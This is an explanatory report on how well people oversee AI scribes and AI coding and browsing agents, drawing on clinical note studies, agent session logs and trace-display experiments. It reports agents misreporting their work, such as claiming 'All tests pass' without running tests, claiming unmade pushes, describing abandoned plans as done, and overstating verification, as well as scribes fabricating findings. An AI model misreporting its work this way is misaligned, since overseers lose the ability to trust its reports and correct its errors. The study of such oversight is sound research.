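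Doctors made no edits to 14.9% of the 960 drafts for which the vendor supplied data. About two-thirds of the rated drafts had nothing wrong with them, so a doctor could have read a draft carefully and still left it unedited. The edit data can't show whether a doctor did that or never looked at the draft.

Buyers have not always given accuracy much weight. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 scribe vendors, each of which had submitted notes on the same two simulated visits. Twelve of the systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine fabricated information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. Accuracy was worth 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score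 zero for accuracy and still be approved.

The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a test in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. Blinded raters scored the human notes higher in every case. In the worst case, which had background noise, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The rating scale is not very reliable, though. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier test of it on emergency notes in which two ratings of the same note barely correlated.

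AI scribes save doctors a little time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 doctors, found that one of the two scribes tested cut note-writing time by 9.5% compared with usual care, while the other made no significant difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which diluted any effect. A second randomised trial found a larger saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day with no loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's summary, *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

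HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) reports on a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. Those who adopted an AI scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients. Most adopters had chosen to use the scribe, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

Sixteen minutes saved over those eight hours is only 48 seconds per patient for a doctor who sees 20 patients. The measured time already includes whatever checking the clinicians did, so one more minute of checking per note would use up the whole saving. Notes have become longer with scribes in some places and shorter in others, so the time needed for a proper check would also vary.

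### How much of its work an agent reports

Berdahl and colleagues needed observers and recorders in the room because an EHR does not independently record what the doctor does. An agent's harness does record what the agent does, so researchers can compare the agent's account with its work across thousands of runs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this with 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls.

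Their first measure is omission, the share of logged actions that the self-report does not refer to. They split each report into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

In the auth.ts run, the closing message was "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." Its two claims cover the edit and the second test run, which are two of the agent's five actions, so omission is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so reports covered about 9% of the agents' actions on average.

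The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log someone could rebuild from the report alone. A language model read only the report and listed the actions it implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. The researchers then compared the number of actions of each type with the log:

recoverability = 2 × matching actions ÷ (listed actions + logged actions)

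A score of 1 means that the list and the log have the same number of actions of each type. The model might list one write and one command from the auth.ts message. Both match two of the log's five actions, so the score is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 5), or 0.57. The real reports averaged 0.202.

These results are less bad than they sound, because both measures mostly reflect how short the reports were. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so even a perfectly honest report of four claims would omit at least 55 actions, for an omission score of 0.93. The median in the real sessions was 0.95. Report length limits recoverability too. A correct list of four actions, set against a log of 59, scores about 0.13, and the real median was 0.14. Medians from separate distributions don't combine exactly, but the match is close.

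Reports should be short, because a report that mentioned all 59 actions would be another log for the developer to have summarized. The agent's choice of which four things to mention matters more than how many it leaves out. If the agent had deleted the expired-login check in auth.ts, its omission score would still be 0.6, because the formula gives a dangerous edit the same weight as opening a file.

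Omissions from reports were 1.6 percentage points more common in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is far too small to use omissions as a warning sign that the work had gone wrong.

The recoverability test used a model rather than human readers. The researchers told the model not to add actions just because a competent agent would plausibly have taken them. A developer could rebuild more of the log by making such inferences, knowing, for example, that an agent must usually open a file before editing it. But the test asked only for types of action, so even a perfect reconstruction would not show which file the agent had edited, or how.

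### When the agent departs from its plan

Agents often change course, and there is nothing wrong with that. In sessions with a recoverable plan, they abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had announced, and developers were no more likely to correct the work afterwards when an agent had strayed further from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether the final report described the plan or the work actually done.

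They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types. For each report they calculated the share of its steps that appear in the plan in the same order, and subtracted the share that appear in the log in the same order:

drift = share of the report found in the plan − share of the report found in the log

The repair index is positive when the report is closer to the plan than to the log, and negative when it is closer to the log.

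For example, an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, makes the edit and stops, then reports that it edited the file and that the tests pass. Both reported steps, the edit and the test run, are in the plan, a share of 1. Only the edit is in the log, a share of 0.5, so the drift is 0.5.

Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, log and report, the median drift was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. When an agent followed its plan exactly, the report was typically closer to the log. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was almost as strong after the researchers adjusted for the lengths of all three records.

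A developer who compares the agent's report with the plan they approved could be misled, because the two may agree most closely in sessions where the agent departed from the plan.

Some of the correlation may come from how the researchers measured it. Both calculations use the log, so if their software misclassified a logged action, the log would look further from both the plan and the report. The overall pattern is probably real, but the typical report had only four claims, so a single drift score is too crude to judge a report by.

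The data also don't show why drift happens. The model may have learned to write tidy accounts, or it may base its summary on the plan. Something similar happens in medicine without any agent. The intensive care note about stopping a heart drug kept an abandoned plan in the record, and the AI scribe recorded a planned heart tracing as done although it had not been arranged.

### "All tests pass"

One agent ended its session by claiming "All tests pass," but it had never run the tests. The twelve actions in its log were all file reads or text searches through the test files.

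Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found this by comparing 99 claims with the logs by hand. Another agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no command that would do so. Others gave counts, such as 62 new tests, that nobody could confirm from the few edits in the log. But many claims were accurate. For example, an agent that reported committing a merge had run the commands for it.

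The researchers found support in the log for only 36 of the 99 claims. The sample came from the harder claims, those that simple text matching could not place, and a claim without support in the log may still be true. For instance, an agent that never ran the tests may still be right that they pass. The researchers also had a language model judge the claims in every session, but it was too lenient to give a usable rate. The rate of false self-reports therefore remains unknown. The study covers only coding, and 83% of the sessions used a single product, Claude Code.

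About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as a passing test or a fixed bug. Busy developers often want to know these most, but they are harder to check against a log than a claim that the agent edited a particular file, because the developer has to find the step that established the outcome, and there may not be one.

### Making false statements easier to catch

Hospitals have tried banning copying. According to Grattan and colleagues, earlier studies found that a ban reduced readmissions but did not curb copying for long. Many clinicians know that copying introduces errors and still think it worth the risk. A ban on agents writing summaries would probably have a similar result, because developers who have no time to read the log would still ask for a summary.

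Marking copied text is a milder remedy. Epic's software already records where each character in a note came from, which let the reviewer in the intensive care study view the copied text separately. An EHR could mark copied text for every reader and show the date and author of the original. A doctor who sees that "No new imaging" is two days old has a reason to check for scans. Marking would help least with omissions, the most common error, because there is no text to mark. The labels can also be wrong, since Epic may credit someone who copied a passage instead of the person who first wrote it. Grattan and colleagues recommend giving doctors figures on how much they copy, but they did not test whether those figures or visible marking reduce errors.

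For agents, the equivalent is to link each claim in the self-report to the action behind it. Several research tools do this, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's matching illustrates the difficulty. Simple rules that searched the log for a file name or command from the claim settled 45% of the claims. Most of the rest went to a language model, with the leniency already described.

Even a successful match can point a reviewer to the wrong log entry. Their rule linked each claim to the first entry that mentioned the file, which might only record the agent opening it. That is good enough for counting, but a reviewer who clicks on "Fixed the auth bug" needs to land on the edit itself, where the deleted line would be visible.

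Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also suggest that the interface flag any claimed outcome that no action in the log verified. For tests, the harness could do this without a language model, provided the developers tell it which commands run them. When a report claims that the tests pass, the harness would look for the most recent test run and attach one of these labels:

- No test run in this session.
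- Tests ran, but the agent edited the code afterwards.
- The last test run failed.
- The last test run passed, with no edits since.

The second label matters because a passing result goes out of date, just as a copied sentence in a clinical note does. A scribe could use a similar rule. The clinic's booking system records which visits were telephone calls, so software could flag any examination findings in those notes before the doctor signs. Neither rule requires interpreting the whole document.

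These are proposals, and no trial has yet tested whether such flags help people catch more errors. Some would be false alarms, for example when a separate system runs the tests after the agent has finished. An agent that had deleted the expired-login check would still correctly receive the fourth label, because no test covers expired logins.

Links and flags also work only on claims the agent makes. If the agent deletes a folder and doesn't report it, there is no claim to check, so the harness has to add the missing item. It could start with actions that are hard to undo. In the coding sessions, 1,148 of the 355,942 actions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting the code's shared history. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for the harness to list each one under the agent's closing message.

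## Finding out who reads the record

An accurate record helps people correct mistakes only if somebody reads it. Hospitals can measure reading because an EHR logs each time a user opens a note. Researchers have also tracked doctors' eye movements as they read and surveyed doctors about what they miss. The evidence on agents is more limited, and consists mainly of interviews with developers, one very small observational study, and public data on who reviewed agent-written code.

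### What access logs show

*Use of electronic clinical documentation* (Hripcsak, Vawdrey and colleagues, 2011) used access logs to trace who opened notes at an urban academic medical centre. Nobody read 16% of the notes. Other staff never read 8% of trainee doctors' notes, 16% of senior doctors' notes and 38% of nurses' notes. Doctors read fewer than 20% of the nursing notes, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *An EMR Feature Detrimental to Teamwork and Patient Safety* (2011), a newsletter article on the same study. Nurses may have told doctors the same things in person, which access logs don't record.

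Some notes are read often. In *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021) counted 4,036 views of 250 notes from two teaching hospitals, or about 16 per note. Doctors were more likely to read notes signed before noon, while nurses read late notes as often as early ones. Authors signed 29% of notes after 4 p.m., when many of the doctors who might have used them were about to go home.

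An individual doctor nevertheless opens very little of what is available. Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, examined 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic. The ophthalmologists opened a median of one earlier note per visit, and an average of 2.6% of the notes available. In about half of the visits they opened none of the patient's previous eye-clinic visit notes. Jiang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning to predict notes for chart review in the oncology setting*, found a similar share for 1,800 cancer patients. Clinicians read 66,762 notes and left 1,648,068 unread, so they read about 4%. (A note that stayed unread between several visits counts more than once.)

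These results are compatible with the 16 views per note, because 16 people can open the same note while each ignores nearly everything else in the patient's record. Someone responsible for oversight needs to know whether the person making a decision opened the entry relevant to it, and they can't learn that from the total number of views.

Access logs also overstate reading in one way and understate it in another. They overstate it because people can open a note without reading it. *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, a study of doctors reviewing complex cases, counted notes that stayed open for at least five seconds. At 240 words a minute, a doctor can read 20 words in that time, while the average note in Payne and colleagues' hospitals had 886.

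Doctors can, however, learn what a note contains without opening it. The eye-clinic logs did not fully capture summary screens and omitted the separate imaging systems. Technicians also read notes before the doctor arrived and started the new note themselves. These staff were the only readers of 39% of the notes that anyone opened. Chen and colleagues therefore caution that their figures don't imply poor care. But the figures do mean that the doctor often depends on what a technician chooses to pass on, much as a developer depends on what an agent chooses to put in its closing message.

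### Where doctors look within a note

Eye tracking can show which parts of an open note a doctor looks at. In *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?*, Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014) tracked ten hospital doctors as they read three notes. The doctors spent the most time on the "Impression and Plan" section, and read it slowly. They went quickly through medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results, even when those sections were longer. When the doctors then gave a practice verbal handover, only 9% of what they said came from outside the plan.

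Much of this is sensible, because a handover is mostly about the plan and an experienced doctor can take in a table of normal results at a glance. An eye tracker records where someone looked but not what they understood. The ten doctors may also have read more carefully than they would at the end of a shift, because they knew their eyes were being tracked.

Still, reading mainly the plan is risky if the plan is out of date. In the notes Payne and colleagues studied, the assessment and plan made up about two-thirds of the average note, partly because writers copied the previous day's text and added to it. One plan still included "will obtain MRI" even though the patient had already had the scan and the result was elsewhere in the same note. A doctor who read the plan closely and skimmed the rest could have missed the result. A developer who reads an agent's closing message and scrolls past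 the edits takes the same risk.

### Inboxes and missed test results

Doctors miss some test results even though the software delivers them to the right doctor's inbox. Singh, Spitzmueller and Petersen (2013), in *Information overload and missed test results in electronic health record–based settings*, surveyed primary-care practitioners in the Veterans Affairs system, which provides health care to US military veterans. The 2,590 who replied reported a median of 63 notifications a day, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Information overload’ may cause missed EHR alerts* (2013). Almost 70% said they received more than they could manage effectively, and 29.8% said that in the past year they had missed an abnormal result and delayed a patient's care.

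The number of notifications practitioners reported did not predict whether they had missed a result. But those who felt they had more than they could manage had 2.2 times the odds of having missed one, and those who found the software easy to use had lower odds. Cutting notifications may therefore not be enough if people still lack the time or tools to deal with the rest. The survey can't establish this, because someone who has recently missed a result may be more inclined to call their inbox unmanageable.

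People also misjudge their own workload. Two-thirds of the trainee doctors at Hripcsak and colleagues' hospital thought they spent over four hours a day writing notes, but the logs showed an average of about 65 minutes, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Even if the logs missed some of the work, the gap is a good reason not to rely on reviewers' own estimates of how much they read.

More recent data suggest that inboxes still take a lot of time. *System-Level Factors and Time Spent on Electronic Health Records* reports that in 2021 primary-care doctors spent a median of 7.8 minutes on the inbox per patient visit. At that rate, a doctor who sees 15 patients a day would spend nearly two hours on it.

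Another approach is to check whether the right action followed a test result, regardless of who opened it. In *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results*, a trial at 11 VA sites, software searched for abnormal results that staff appeared to have missed. It flagged 25% of 5,130 abnormal results related to colorectal cancer and 33% of 7,314 related to lung cancer.

Records of who opened a message may also fail to show whether anyone acted on the information. In an earlier VA study described in AuntMinnie's *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored, study shows*, doctors left 217 of 1,196 critical imaging alerts unopened for up to four weeks. The researchers found no documented follow-up for 131 of them, but somebody had followed up on the other 86. An organisation that supervises agents should track both whether a reviewer opened a risky edit and what happened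 to it afterwards.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- Setting limits beforehand. Some listed things the agent must never delete, or maintained a file of instructions about the project. Others left the default settings alone.
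- Planning with the agent. They agreed on an approach, divided the job into small pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves.
- Watching it work. Few did this, and most never went looking at the agent's reasoning during a run. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.
- Reviewing afterwards. They read the changed code, ran tests, or asked another language model to check the work.

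The developers, interviewed in July and August 2025, rarely watched their agents work, probably because they assigned small jobs that finished quickly. That explanation won't hold for agents that work unattended for hours.

Reviewing took more effort than the developers liked. They found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and one said it took a long time to work out how to change a font size. Each correction also gave them more to read, because the agent might have changed something else while fixing the fault. To save time, they relied on four shortcuts.

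Some treated the agreed plan as a description of what the agent had done, though agents in real coding sessions abandon more than a quarter of the steps they announce. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This method is only as reliable as the tests, and would miss the deleted expired-login check in auth.ts. Some skimmed, for example by looking only at the names and inputs of new functions.

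Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when working with something unfamiliar. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, yet admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." An access log would record this as a complete review.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair for skimming and testing, since nobody can read everything. It is harder to defend trusting the agent most where the reviewer is least able to spot a mistake.

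Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the group were at well-resourced technology companies. Interviews also reveal only what people remember and are willing to admit. One developer said, "I read every single line," and the researchers had no log to check this against.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched only four engineers, each of whom asked an agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four paid close attention at the start, and three carefully read the conversation in which the agent set out its plan. Once the agent began producing code and output, two looked away from the laptop, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. The engineers checked whether the Excel file was right and, when it was, left the code alone.

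Afterwards, none of the four engineers could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did. The function count is a weak test, because a reviewer can read code properly and still forget how many parts it has. The script also handled a minor chore, and the researchers had not planted any errors for the engineers to miss. Still, the study suggests that reviewers may pay the least attention when the agent gives them the most to read.

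### Agent code merged without a reviewer

Public code repositories provide larger samples. A developer or agent proposes a set of changes, called a pull request, and someone merges it into the project. Repositories show whether a second person reviewed the changes before they were merged.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), which tracks agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, reports that 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer in its sample from 7 May to 5 June 2026. In its sample from 16 July to 14 August, the share was 54.5% of 268. Both samples included only repositories that belonged to an organisation or that at least ten users had starred (bookmarked). The rise may be real, but the samples are small, and Amplifying notes that its figures can change as coverage improves.

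The rates varied widely by product. In the earlier period, 87.5% of merged pull requests from Cursor had a human reviewer, compared with 33.3% of those from Claude Code. The difference probably reflects how people use the tools as well as how careful they are. A developer who reads Claude Code's edits in the terminal before submitting them may leave no review on GitHub.

Other samples give very different results. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests and kept the 9,799 (89%) that had human review. Their set included rejected requests, which Amplifying's figures leave out. No single rate of unreviewed agent code applies to every project, so a company has to measure its own.

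Acceptance rates are little help in finding out who reads the record. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, and merged 54.9% of the accepted ones without changes. Someone may have read those unchanged pull requests carefully or not at all, as with the scribe drafts that doctors left unedited.

*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on research in which projects merged nearly the same share of agent pull requests with one reviewer (81.2%) as with several (80.3%). But single reviewers mostly handled new features and groups mostly handled fixes, and the data did not cover whether the merged code later failed.

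### A reading budget

Whether anyone could read the whole log depends partly on how long it takes. The median coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study had 59 actions. Assuming a reviewer needs 20 seconds per action, which is optimistic for a long edit, one session takes just under 20 minutes (59 × 20 = 1,180 seconds) and ten take about three hours and 17 minutes.

Suppose the reviewer has one hour for those ten sessions, which is enough to read 180 of the 590 actions. They could read three sessions in full, which gives them the context of each action but leaves seven sessions unread. They could also pick 180 actions at random, or start with the actions most likely to do damage.

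For the last option, suppose that 59 of the 590 actions, such as changes to login code, deletions and payments, meet a written definition of high risk and contain 60% of the serious errors. The reviewer reads all 59 and uses the remaining time to read 121 of the other 531 at random. On average, they then read 69% of the serious errors (0.6 + 0.4 × 121/531).

| How the reviewer spends the time | Actions read | Expected share of serious errors read |
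| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, in 3 hours 17 minutes | 590 | 100% |
| Three randomly chosen sessions in full, in one hour | 177 | 30% |
| Random actions, in one hour | 180 | 31% |
| High-risk actions, then random ones, in one hour | 180 | 69% |

The 69% depends on the invented figure of 60%. If the definition of high risk did not help predict errors, the 59 high-risk actions would contain 10% of the errors, and the reviewer would read 0.1 + 0.9 × 121/531, or 31%, of all errors, the same as with random reading. Reading by risk does worse than random reading only if errors are rarer in the high-risk group than elsewhere, which could happen if the definition covers familiar dangers that the agent already handles well. All these figures are for errors the reviewer reads, and the reviewer may still fail to recognise them.

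The random part of the hour finds few errors, but it shows how many the definition of high risk could be missing. A reviewer who reads only high-risk actions can't learn this. If *n* randomly chosen actions contain no errors, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 121 actions, that is 2.5%, or about 13 errors among the 531 lower-risk actions. After 20 such days without an error, the limit falls to 3/2,420, or 0.12%, which is less than one error a day.

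At the rate in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, ten sessions contain about two irreversible commands, which a reviewer can read in under a minute. But an ordinary edit that removes the expired-login check would not count as an irreversible command. A useful definition of a risky action therefore has to include which files the agent changed as well as which commands it ran.

An action can also be hard to judge in isolation. Deleting the line might look like tidying up until the reviewer sees that the agent had just failed a test. A reviewer should expect to open the entries around a risky action, and therefore to get through fewer than 180 risky actions in the hour.

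### Skipping by risk or by fatigue

Unread records may not be a problem if skilled people know what to skip, and the clinical evidence partly supports this. Jiang and colleagues built a model that picked the ten notes a cancer doctor was most likely to want. Two clinicians tried its selections for five patients and found no other relevant notes when free to search the rest of the record. If that is typical, most of the unread 96% did not matter for the task.

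But the model learned from access logs. Jiang and colleagues warn that these logs reflect what clinicians currently read, not what they ideally should read, and may be biased towards recent notes by doctors. The model could rank a nurse's note about a new symptom low because doctors rarely open nurses' notes, even if it is the most important note in the record.

Selective reading is sensible when people decide what to skip based on risk. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study read production code closely and let the agent run freely on prototypes. Skipping whatever arrives late in the day or after a long stretch of output is much less sensible, but reviewers may not notice the difference because in both cases they feel they have read enough.

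An organisation can use its own access logs to check whether reviewers skip entries because the risk is low or because they are tired, provided it has defined high risk in advance. It should compare how often reviewers open high-risk entries in the morning and the late afternoon, at the start and end of the queue, and on quiet and busy days. If reviewers are choosing by risk, they will open nearly all high-risk entries throughout and cut back only on low-risk ones when time is short. If they are skipping entries because they are tired, they will open fewer of both.

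Reviewers also need a way to record that they ran out of time. If the software lets them only approve or reject a whole session, a tired reviewer will probably approve it, and the log will show a review of actions that nobody read. A third option, such as "not reviewed", would let whoever decides whether the code can go live see that those actions still need to be read.

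## Presenting a long record so that errors can be found

The layout of a record affects how likely a reviewer is to miss an error, even after opening the right part. A list of every step includes the faulty one among dozens of routine ones. A summary is short enough to read, but it may leave out the faulty step or make it look normal. For example, "Edited auth.ts and re-ran the tests" would accurately summarize the run in which the agent deleted the expired-login check.

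Most of a typical log is not needed for checking the result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents and labelled each step according to whether a reader would need it to verify the answer. The average run had 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were needed. The rest included page loads, abandoned searches and failed clicks. A display could therefore hide about three-quarters of the steps without losing any that a reader needs, if it could correctly identify which ones to keep. The labelling took two researchers about 20 hours.

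### What people miss in a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at once and could watch the agent, correct it or start again.

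A pizza order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and a search for tuna recipes went wrong in five of ten. The third task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

Most of the aquarium errors were easy to overlook. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching then. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained two.

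These are joint failures of the agent and the person, so they don't show how often people miss errors. But they fit with how participants checked the work. Many looked at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. A total based on an estimated ticket price looks ordinary, so such a reviewer has no reason to open the trace.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

The second study compared three shorter displays. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the answers from completed runs were right. The full trace was always available beside the new display.

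- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation display gave a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification display listed the requirements that a right answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one that the agent had completed. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would not bring guests.

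| Display | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The percentages of wrong answers spotted correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so the best and worst displays differ by six judgements. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People spent longest with the requirements list and went back to the full trace most often when using it (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for citations), so some of its advantage may come from the extra checking.

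Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a run with a small error usually follows the same process as a run without one. The agent looks up the prices, multiplies by the number of visits and subtracts the cost of the passes whether the youth price is real or estimated, so a flowchart of those actions would look the same in both cases.

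A process that looks reasonable is only weak evidence that the answer is right, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that its process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with right answers and 90% of runs with wrong ones. If the process looks reasonable, the chance that the answer is wrong is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95), or 49%, barely below the original 50%. A strange process is much more informative. It occurs in 5% of runs with right answers and 10% of runs with wrong ones, so it raises the chance of a wrong answer to 67%. Participants did find some errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step they would have taken.

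Screenshots of the evidence could mislead people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing the information they would have relied on themselves. Another pointed out that citations let a user check the path the agent took but not the sources it never opened.

Removing the process altogether isn't a good solution either, because some participants found the requirements list disjointed and struggled to connect it with what the agent had done.

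### Faster checking with little change in accuracy

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements and assumptions directly to the full trace. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick if completed, a yellow question mark if unknown or a red cross if contradicted. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the old trace for four answers and the new display for the other four.

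People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the old trace and 37 (77%) with the new display. Calculating from the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. The difference came from the right answers, which people mistakenly rejected twice with the old trace and never with the new display.

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the new display (an average of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6), so confidence was a poor sign that the display had helped.

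With so few people, the results are uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the new display | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | +0.18 | −0.52 to +0.94 |
| Time taken when catching an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to +0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | +0.85 | +0.01 to +1.88 |

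The display might therefore improve accuracy considerably, or make it worse. Even the time saving could be due to chance.

The green ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand, following the agent's reasoning, so the display showed a tick even if the trace wrongly treated a requirement as complete. Software that produced the annotations automatically could copy the agent's mistakes and add some of its own. Agents do overstate what they have checked. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes one that found the correct title of an essay but claimed, without support, to have independently verified every condition in the question.

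Participants could also use the browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Few people would go to that much trouble in everyday use.

Zhang and colleagues tried a more interactive display, which shows working copies of the web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's search filters still applied and the relevant text highlighted. If the agent has searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can correct the location on the page and see the new results. They compared this with a display that had the agent's answer and ordinary links to its sources. Both displays included the step-by-step trace.

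Fourteen people used each version for four tasks. They finished with the right answer in 82% of tasks with the interactive pages and 75% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with the pages and 17 without. The tasks they got right took them an average of 130 seconds with the pages and 168 without. Their confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with the pages and 4.8 without. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had taken them correctly.

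The selection software found 86% of the pages the researchers had labelled as evidence. A reviewer would therefore be missing about one relevant page in seven, and nothing on the screen would indicate this.

### Finding information and judging the work

New displays have produced larger gains when researchers asked people to find particular information. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that separates an agent's reasoning from its tool calls and shows how long it spent on each part of a task. Eight people answered questions about two runs, such as which files the agent had produced. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with the new display and 145 with an existing one, a reduction of 38%. Average accuracy was 93% with the new display and 80% with the existing one, although one score of 50% pulled down the average for the existing display.

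The quiz also included instructions on where to look for the relevant information. That was a fair way to compare two unfamiliar displays, but a reviewer who has to approve an agent's work isn't told which details to check, such as the youth ticket price.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to testing judgement. Its display, VibeTrace, shows a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. But participants who were asked where a run went wrong could tell from the question that something had.

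| Study | What people had to do | Average time, old and new display | Accuracy, old and new display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Decide whether an answer is right | 233 s, 221 s | 73%, 77% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Confirm or correct an answer | 168 s, 130 s (correct tasks only) | 75%, 82% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Find facts about a run | 145 s, 90 s | 80%, 93% |
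| Yan and colleagues | Answer set questions about a run and its errors | 100 s, 44 s | 76%, 95% |

The studies used different agents, tasks and displays, so the table can't show that the type of question caused the difference. It does suggest that, before relying on a product's accuracy figures, a buyer should ask what users had to do in the tests that produced them. A display that makes facts easy to find helps someone investigating an incident, because they already know what they are looking for. Someone deciding whether to merge an agent's code needs help working out what to look for.

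Colouring errors red helps only with errors the software can recognise. In one run that Yan and colleagues describe, VibeTrace highlighted three failed operations in red, including an invalid tool call. It would not have highlighted the deletion of the expired-login check, because that edit succeeded.

The log often contains both an agent's mistake and evidence against it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on this evidence. A display that links only to the evidence an agent used may leave out the entry that would prove the agent wrong.

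### Shorter notes, with the plan first

Hospitals have tried to make notes easier to read by changing the forms that doctors fill in. Kahn, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *A Prescription for Note Bloat*, gave first-year doctors at four American teaching hospitals a new template for daily progress notes and a lecture on how to write them. The template imported less data automatically. Doctors had previously pasted in every laboratory result, but the new template had a prompt that ended with "Pertinent labs include", so they had to choose which results to report.

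Average note length fell from 361 lines to 265 at the three hospitals that measured it. The share of notes with only relevant results rose from 29% to 63%, and the share mentioning discharge plans rose from 47% to 78%. Doctors also signed their notes over an hour earlier, which gives colleagues more of the day to use them. Raters scored the new notes higher on all nine quality measures, including accuracy.

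The scores are weaker evidence than the line counts. The raters were teaching doctors involved in the study, were not blinded, and agreed poorly with one another. The first-year doctors had also gained several months of experience by the second sample. At the University of Iowa, 79% of the later notes used the template, but overall quality didn't significantly improve. Among those later notes, the ones written with the template were still shorter and scored better than the ones without it, but doctors chose whether to use it.

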